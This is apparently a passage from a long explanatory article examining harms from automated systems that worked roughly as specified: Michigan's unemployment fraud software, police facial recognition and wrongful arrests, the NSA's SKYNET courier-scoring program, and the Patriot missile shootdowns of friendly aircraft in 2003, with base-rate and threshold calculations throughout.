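Both governments used software to accuse people without having staff check the accusations. Michigan's accusation was more serious because fraud implies dishonesty, while a person can be overpaid benefits through an honest mistake. It is less clear in Michigan than in Australia how much of the error came from the agency's rules and how much from faults in the software.

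Some of those accused sued the state, alleging that it had seized their property without due process (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people falsely accused between 2013 and 2015 could seek money from the state (MIRS News). The state agreed to pay US$20 million that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the last of the disputed findings. The settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), so the average payment was at most about US$6,700.

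## Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use facial recognition software to identify an unknown face, usually from a security camera. The software compares the face with thousands or millions of stored photographs and lists the people who look most like it. It can meet its specification even when everyone on the list is innocent, because it measures resemblance as a proxy for identity. Police forces generally tell officers to check a match before acting on it, unlike the Australian and Michigan welfare agencies, which accused people based on software output that no one had checked. Officers have still arrested the wrong people, sometimes because they checked the match only by looking at the same faces again.

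### How a search works

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one stored face. A police search is one-to-many. The software finds the face in the image and converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train the software so that two photographs of the same person produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. A common measure of the similarity of two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

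similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The program scores how similar the unknown face is to each stored one and returns the highest-scoring candidates. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, and scores from different products are not comparable. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested one product for its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) and found that a pair of identical twins scored as high against each other as two photographs of one person typically do.

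When police search a face database, they can limit the number of candidates returned and set a minimum similarity score, or threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". Without a threshold, the search returns the most similar faces, however poor the resemblance. If the person police are looking for is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.

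The British test shows how much this matters. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs using Cognitec software, which British police use on their national database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the database contains the right person in 300 of them. At the error rates the laboratory measured, the results would be:

| Threshold | Searches that find the right person (of 300) | Searches that return only wrong people (of 700) |
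|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 |
| 0.70 | 299 | 228 |
| 0.80 | 297 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 276 | 0 |

With no threshold, 70% of the top candidates are innocent. The software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. But police usually cannot know beforehand whether the person they want is in the database, so that success rate is little help in judging how far to trust a particular candidate.

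### How false matches grow with the database

Each stored photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person in the image. If *p* is the chance that one stranger's photograph scores above the threshold, and the database holds *N* photographs, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The same laboratory had earlier tested software from the Japanese company NEC. Computer Weekly reports that at the recommended threshold the software falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 images, and one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000. Both figures imply that *p* is about one in 60 million. The last two rows below extend the calculation to larger databases.

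| Photographs in the database | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 19,000,000 | about 1 in 4 |

The British police database holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police do not search it with NEC's software. The formula also treats every stranger as equally likely to match, although some faces resemble far more people than others. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of how an error rate that looks negligible on a short list can become serious in a search of a national database.

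### Test photographs and street images

The best software is improving quickly. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, reports that it came first in most scenarios in NIST's latest test, including a search of police portraits of 12 million people. In NIST's visa and border test, its new software made over 40% fewer identification errors than its 2025 entry.

False match rates still differ across demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software, cites an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists of the leading system in March 2025. In that analysis, the system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The ratio does not show how common the errors are, since 358 times a tiny rate may still be small.

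Neither NIST's main 2018 test nor the British laboratory's test shows how often software fails on poor security camera images, in which the face may be small, blurred, seen from above and partly hidden by a cap. NIST's main test set consisted of 26.6 million portraits taken in reasonably well-controlled conditions. The British laboratory photographed actors, extras and police cadets, some with ordinary cameras and phones in uncontrolled light, but even those images were in focus, with the whole face visible and about 200 pixels between the eyes.

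Police may also run older software than the version that ranks highest. British forces were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's product when version 5.9 was available, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Between those versions, the company had completely replaced the part that finds faces in an image.

### What the British test found

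The laboratory also measured errors by ethnicity, sex and age. The table shows the share of searches that returned someone else when the person being searched for was not in the database.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
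| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate was 0.1% for white women, 0.4% for Black men and about 10% for Black women, so an average for a whole ethnic group can hide large differences within it. People under 42 had higher rates than older people.

These errors directly harm people whose photographs are already in the database, rather than the unknown person in the image. Most false candidates belong to the same ethnic group and sex as that person. To estimate who would be wrongly matched, the laboratory recalculated the results as if police searched for people of each group in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the wrong top candidates but about 7% of arrests. White men made up 29% of the wrong top candidates and 69% of arrests. The test database held equal numbers from each group, unlike a real police database, so the actual shares will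 differ.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the results in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) attributed the problem to "a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software would return the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person was in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the large differences between groups appear.

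### A higher threshold, reversed within weeks

Officials had known about the problem for well over a year. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that the laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of them that October. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, to describe what police did in between.

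Police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the differences between groups. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

Some of the lost leads must have been correct matches, but nobody has published how many. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of police images, most of the leads the forces lost were probably wrong. But a blurred image can also lower the score of a correct match, so the higher threshold may have made police miss many more real suspects than the test suggests. To find out, forces would have to record which candidates later turned out to be correct.

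A chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it, according to Jones (2026), in another answer titled *Police*. The council knew that a lower setting would put more innocent people on candidate lists, particularly women and people from ethnic minorities, and accepted this error to get extra leads. The people on those lists had no say, and the data protection regulator did not know. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

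Before the Home Office published the test, police had reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and had bought new software from Idemia. The new software produced no false matches for any group at the thresholds reported in Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The laboratory used a similar set of photographs, so the result does not show how the software will perform on poor security footage. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can start using the software in 2027, and promises a law on police facial recognition and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

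### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about US$3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave police the surveillance video. An examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a still from it against a database that included driver's licence photographs. From the results, the examiner picked an old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb. The examiner's report warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not give police probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

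Detroit police then needed more evidence, so they showed an employee of the security contractor a line-up of Williams's photograph and five others. She had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief's face only from the video. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to obtain an arrest warrant.

In January 2020, officers handcuffed Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the image of the thief, he held it beside his face to show that he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

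Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him US$300,000 and change its rules. Under the settlement:

- Police may not arrest anyone on the strength of a facial recognition result alone, or of a result followed directly by a photo line-up.
- They may not put someone in a line-up because of a facial recognition result unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
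- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- It must review the cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports three misidentification cases that led to lawsuits against the city. Detroit police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. The drop suggests that stricter rules discourage use, but it does not show how many of the searches police didn't run would have solved a crime.

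### Why a witness adds so little

Police rules commonly treat a match as a lead that officers must support with other evidence. The rule is sensible if officers then check phone records, travel or stolen goods, but it gives little protection if they show a witness the candidate's photograph.

Suppose police trace a suspect through a car's number plate, and the evidence so far makes guilt and innocence equally likely. A witness would pick the suspect from a line-up 60% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 10% of the time if innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt rises from 50% to about 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7).

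Now suppose that police found the suspect through facial recognition. If the suspect is innocent, the software selected them from millions of people because they look like the culprit, and a witness might pick them 50% of the time. The same choice now raises the probability of guilt only to about 55% (0.6 ÷ 1.1). These percentages are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. The software and the witness respond to the same resemblance, so the witness's choice is not independent evidence.

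In Williams's case the choice was even weaker evidence, because the contractor's employee was comparing his photograph with the same video the software had searched. British police have a trained operator and then an investigating officer compare the faces. Those checks can catch a poor match, but a close lookalike may pass both, and automation bias can weaken them further.

The British inspectorate's November 2026 report found that some investigators did not realise facial recognition results were intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account. Others made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a result. Inspectors also found searches that used blurred images or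 images containing several faces. British police and the National Crime Agency ran 291,341 retrospective facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, CaraComp reports, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Police do not always record their searches, so it may be impossible to trace why a person became a suspect.

### Arrests since 2025

In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was accused of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. Facial recognition had put him on a list of possible matches, and the victim picked him from a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which provides defence lawyers in the city, cited a wrongful arrest after a false match when it asked the police department's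 inspector general to investigate breaches of the department's rules. The department replied that it does not use facial recognition to establish probable cause or make an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*. The department described its rule accurately, but the rule allows a line-up to provide the probable cause.

A Tennessee grandmother, Angela Lipps, spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly linked her to a bank fraud. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that she is white, whereas most people known to have suffered from such face recognition errors are not. It argues that wider use of the technology will increasingly expose everyone to them.

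In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, over a burglary in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers handcuffed him at his home in Southampton and held him for almost ten hours. Briefly's article of the same title quotes Choudhury as saying the suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. He believes the officer simply saw "a brown person with curly hair".

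The number of such arrests is uncertain. The Washington Post had counted at least eight in the United States by January 2025, and the New York and Tennessee cases bring the total to at least ten. Wilding and Boffey write that British forces had reported none from searches of the national database by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. Cases usually become public when the person arrested has an alibi, a lawyer or a reporter's attention. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail may never learn that a facial recognition match led to the arrest.

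### What police gain

Police value the technology mainly for its speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study which found that identifying someone typically takes minutes with a search of stored photographs and about fourteen days without one. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Police ran a search using images from security cameras, including the one on the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He was later jailed for life. Faster identification can prevent another attack, and a search can also identify a missing or dead person.

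Police also use live systems, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Home Office credits fixed live cameras in the London district of Croydon with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and says crime there fell by 10.5% from the year before. Without a comparison with similar districts, it is hard to know how much of that fall the cameras caused. Bot Mutiny reports that a live system scanned 1.38 million faces in a five-month trial in Western Australia and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, though a civil liberties group disputes how police calculated the error rate. These results provide little evidence about searches of stored photographs, which usually involve much larger databases and often worse images.

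Supporters can also point out that police made mistakes long before they had this software. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly two thirds of the several hundred American convictions that DNA tests have overturned. That figure doesn't measure how often witnesses are wrong, since courts overturn only convictions that someone has reason to question, but it is a good reason to want better evidence than a stranger's memory. Facial recognition might reduce such errors if officers checked the suspects it found against phone records or fingerprints. When they go straight from the search to a line-up, they still depend on the witness, and they make the witness's task harder by including a lookalike.

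The crimes solved with facial recognition cannot simply be weighed against the wrongful arrests, because police publish examples of solved crimes but not the number of searches that led officers to the wrong person. The solved cases also do not show that police needed a low threshold or weak rules on corroboration.

### Who paid

Robert Williams sued the city of Detroit, its police chief and a detective, but not the makers of the software, and Detroit's taxpayers paid for his settlement. Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police, the force that investigated the burglary. No officer appears to have lost their job over the arrests described here.

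The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted and searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

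## SKYNET: searching a whole population's phone records for couriers

SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), started with the phones of a few known al-Qaeda couriers and searched about 55 million phones in Pakistan for others used in similar ways. The Intercept (2015) revealed the program when it published two sets of slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The program only scored phones, and people still dispute whether anyone died because of those scores.

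Intelligence agencies traditionally start from a known plot or suspect. McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, contrasts this with analysing everyone's routine activity to find people nobody suspects. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place partly by tracking the phone use of a particular courier, whereas SKYNET was meant to find couriers the agencies had never heard of.

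### From phone records to a score

A mobile network records which towers a phone connects to, which numbers it calls and when. These records are called metadata because they exclude what people say. The NSA got them from major Pakistani telecoms companies, but the slides do not show how. It tracked "selectors", identifiers such as a phone number or SIM card. One person can have several, so 55 million selectors represent fewer than 55 million people.

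NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), the slides on the search for couriers, describes how analysts calculated 80 features for each phone. These included how many calls it received each day and how many different towers it had used, since couriers travelled more than most people. The other slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), list further signs, including frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that only receive calls, overnight trips and visits to airports. Analysts also looked for particular journeys, such as from Peshawar to Lahore and back within a month.

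The analysts first averaged the features of the known couriers' phones and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average. This worked poorly, so they tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones by a series of yes/no questions, for example whether a phone used more than 40 towers last week and, if so, whether it made fewer than two calls a day. During training, the computer picks the questions that best separate the couriers' phones from ordinary ones.

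A single tree easily picks up accidental patterns in its examples. A random forest therefore trains each tree on a different random sample of the records and lets it choose from only some of the features at each step. If 430 of 500 trees vote "courier", the phone scores 0.86. The score measures how closely a phone's use resembles that of the known couriers, and the NSA used this resemblance as a proxy for being a courier.

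### Testing the program on seven known couriers

The analysts had only seven phone identities for known couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. They set one aside, trained the software on the other six and checked how highly it scored the one they had set aside. They did this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones chosen at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This was reasonable because couriers are so rare that the sample probably contained none.

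They then set the threshold so that the software missed half of the known couriers and measured the false positive rate among the ordinary phones. They also counted how many of the highest-scoring phones were "tasked", meaning the NSA was already monitoring them. The third column below shows how many false positives each rate would produce among 55 million phones.

| Method | False positive rate | Wrong flags among 55 million | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
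|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27,500,000 | 0.64 expected |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 11,000,000 | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest, known couriers and extra phones | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

The extra phones came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". Analysts kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This gave the software more examples but made the method partly circular, because the software learned to recognise couriers from phones that analysts had chosen for matching their idea of how couriers travel.

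Seven couriers are too few to measure the miss rate well. If the seven were a random sample of all couriers, a threshold that catches about half of them might catch roughly 18% to 82% of the rest. The false positive rate is also uncertain, since 0.008% of 100,000 phones is only eight.

Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, explain why such a shortage of examples is hard to fix. The more features a program considers, the more likely it is to find some that happen to separate the few known terrorists from everyone else. It then does well on the training examples and badly on new people, a problem called overfitting. More examples would help, but if they come from inaccurate watch lists, the program will learn the lists' mistakes.

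### Why almost every flag would be wrong

A false positive rate of 0.008% is low, but couriers make up an even smaller share of the population. Nobody has published how many there were, so the table below gives the false discovery rate for three possible numbers, assuming that the program catches half of the couriers.

| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | Flags that are wrong, at 0.18% | Flags that are wrong, at 0.008% |
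|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99.95% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 95.2% | 46.8% |

Even at the lower false positive rate, there would have to be about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan for half the flags to be right. The NSA was looking for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and there were surely far fewer of those. If there were 100, the rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million to reach the same accuracy.

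Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also reached the figure of 99,000 false positives. The figure is an estimate of how many phones would score above that threshold, and there is no evidence that the NSA compiled a list of those phones. The slides describe a ranking, and analysts examined the top 100 and top 500.

By that measure the program seemed useful. The top 500 phones included 21 that the NSA was already monitoring, about 33 times as many as chance would produce. An analyst with time to look into 500 phones would do better to start with these than with a random 500. The analysts took the result as a sign that they were "on the right track", but said that much remained to be done.

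But a tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier. The expected figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was already monitoring about one in 780 active phones in Pakistan. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The analysts also did not say whether they had removed the extra training phones from the ranking. If they had not, some of the 21 may have been phones the software had been trained to classify as couriers'.

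The test on 100,000 phones is little evidence about the top of the ranking either. The top 500 of 55 million phones are one in every 110,000, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about one of them. People who score that high by mistake are unlikely to be typical phone users. Many probably have jobs that take them to the same towns as the couriers. Similarly, the false matches in a large face database are the strangers who look most like the suspect.

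Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, compares searches for terrorist plots with the software banks use to spot credit card fraud. When that software raises a false alarm, the bank only has to phone the customer, and fraud is common enough to make the checks worthwhile. A search for terrorist plots, he argues, would raise millions of false alarms for each real one. McKendrick is more hopeful about prediction. She argues that it could reduce the number of people governments monitor closely, but she wants legal limits on what officials may do based on the results.

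### Why Ahmad Zaidan scored so highly

The analysts illustrated their success with Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau. His phone probably scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide shows his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he "works for Al Jazeera".

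Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and had received tapes of his messages for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group and that his work required him to contact such people. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist. In 2010 bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary and worried that someone might be tracking Zaidan to find al-Qaeda's leaders.

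If Zaidan's account is true, he was a false positive, but the software had not malfunctioned. It looked for phones that moved and made calls like a courier's. His did, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda visits many of the same places and speaks to some of the same people. More accurate phone records would not have lowered his score. To tell him apart from a courier, the NSA needed to know why he travelled and what he discussed, which the metadata did not include.

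The analysts did not treat his high score as an error. He already had a watch-list number, so the government had apparently suspected him before SKYNET scored him. The match looked like evidence that the program worked, but if the watch list was wrong about him, the analysts were using one mistake to confirm another. The presentation gives no evidence for the al-Qaeda label, and US officials declined to explain it.

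The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) warned that treating reporting as evidence of terrorism could deter journalists in Pakistan, where they routinely interview militants. Zaidan is now media adviser to Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa. According to Jordan Daily, analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to "one of its former figures". Past ties to the Brotherhood would not make him an al-Qaeda courier.

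### Whether the scores led to drone strikes

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to the killing of thousands of innocent people. The article, summarised in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, discussed the program's errors alongside the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed in US drone strikes. Its main expert source was Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

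Ball objected that developers must test a program on records it has not seen in training. Without this step, he said, the NSA's assessment was "ridiculously optimistic", according to Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*. The analysts did take this step for the seven couriers, whose phones they held out of training in turn. It is less clear whether they did so for ordinary phones. If they trained and tested the software on the same 100,000 ordinary phones, the forest had already learned to score those phones low, and the real false positive rate would be higher than the rate in the slides.

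Ball later gave SC Magazine a milder assessment. He called the random forest a good algorithm, but said the NSA had too little training data, unrepresentative data and inadequate validation. These are serious criticisms of the error rates, but they do not show what officials did with the scores.

Martin Robbins made that objection in the Guardian, questioning whether and how the NSA's results had influenced decisions about whom to kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* sets out both sides and says SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets on its own. It was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

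The numbers also make it implausible that a flag led directly to a strike. Even the lower estimate of wrong flags, 4,400, exceeds the highest estimate of people killed by drones in Pakistan over about a decade. The strikes began in 2004, eight years before the analysts presented their preliminary results. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 416 to 959 civilians among those killed by February 2015, though it could not identify many of the dead. This does not rule out that officials used a much stricter threshold, or that a high score sometimes tipped a decision.

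One reason to take that possibility seriously is that Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". But he was speaking generally, and metadata can also help find someone whom officials have already decided to kill. Some accounts treat the link as established, although neither set of slides mentions a strike. A doctoral researcher writing for CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, describes SKYNET as a joint NSA and CIA operation that gathered metadata as the basis for drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

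The second set mentions a "human in the loop" who would evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. That check would add little if the analyst looked only at the travel that had produced the high score, much as a line-up adds little after a face search. An informant's report or an intercepted conversation would be better evidence, but the public does not know whether analysts needed such evidence before passing on a name.

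It is also not known which threshold the NSA used in practice, whether it kept, improved or dropped the program after 2012, or whether anyone it flagged was later killed. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about SKYNET. Investigators also could not easily check whether people killed in drone strikes had been flagged, because US officials recorded the vast majority of them as "unknown", according to Just Security.

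Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria, sued the US government over their alleged inclusion on its "kill list". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that the judge let Zaidan cite the leaked slides but dismissed his claim, because being in an intelligence database did not show that he was on the list. Zaidan had not alleged that anyone flagged by SKYNET had been the target of a strike.

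Kareem's claim went ahead, but the court dismissed it in September 2019, according to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump* (2019). The government had invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold the classified information he needed to make his case, as Ahl reports in *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist’s Drone Lawsuit*.

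## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. Official inquiries traced how a wrong classification led to a launch, whereas nobody has established whether a SKYNET score ever led to a death. The shootdowns are only partly a case of a system doing what it was specified to do. The Patriot software applied its criteria as written when it classified the Tornado as a missile, but the aircraft's identification equipment had also failed. The F/A-18 was hit after the system displayed a missile that did not exist.

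### From radar detection to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, typically with three operators. The radar can track more than 100 potential targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Between detection and launch:

1. The radar detects an object and follows its movement, creating a "track".
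2. Software classifies the track as an aircraft or a type of missile from its flight profile, such as its speed, height and direction.
3. The system sends an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. Equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with a code. If no reply comes, the software counts this as one sign of a hostile missile.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the software makes a recommendation and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

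Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they work poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations.

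### The loss of the Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew believed their battery was the target. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, Dave Rhys Williams.

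The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. To illustrate with invented speeds, if one type flew at 700 to 1,000 km/h and another at 2,000 to 3,000 km/h, a rule that accepted anything from 700 to 3,000 km/h would cover both but also accept many fighter aircraft. The Tornado's descent met the real criteria. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

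Operational testing had already revealed the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to the military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). The Army had neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, and the cockpit did not warn of every power failure. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure in the aircraft could have disabled both modes.

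The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had that picture.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The planners who set the aircraft's route had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

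### The loss of the F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that was not there. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to Ding, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

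US Central Command, which ran the war, published a less detailed account. It found that two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not identify those procedures, so it is hard to tell how much the soldiers' conduct contributed to the shootdown.

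### What worked as specified and what failed

| Aircraft | Worked as set up | Failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | The software applied broad criteria and treated a missing reply as a sign of a missile. The crew followed their training and the rules for self-defence. | The aircraft's IFF had a fault. The battery lacked Mode 1 codes and its communications equipment. |
| F/A-18 | Automatic mode fired once a launcher was ready. | The system displayed a false track. The officer's order had an effect the officer did not intend. |

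The classification criteria were only partly to blame, because a Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure. But that failure was so dangerous because the software treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile, and the Army had good reason to expect friendly aircraft not to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

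The F/A-18 shootdown is a weaker example of harm from a system that worked as specified because it began with a false track, although the automatic mode then worked as designed.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot's main job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. Over 30 days, batteries engaged nine of them, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. The roughly 60 batteries in the field potentially had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

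The two shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,500 friendly flights (0.005%), but they make up two of the 11 engagements (18%). The second rate is so much higher because hostile targets were rare compared with friendly flights, the same base-rate problem as with SKYNET.

Patriot systems probably misclassified friendly aircraft more often than they fired at them. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, causing no casualties.

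Because of the same ratio, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that an object was a missile. If only one friendly flight in a hundred had failed to reply, a rate invented here for illustration, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine ballistic missiles. About 98% of the silent objects would have been friendly. Patriot also considered the flight profile, but broader criteria for that profile are less useful for distinguishing missiles from aircraft.

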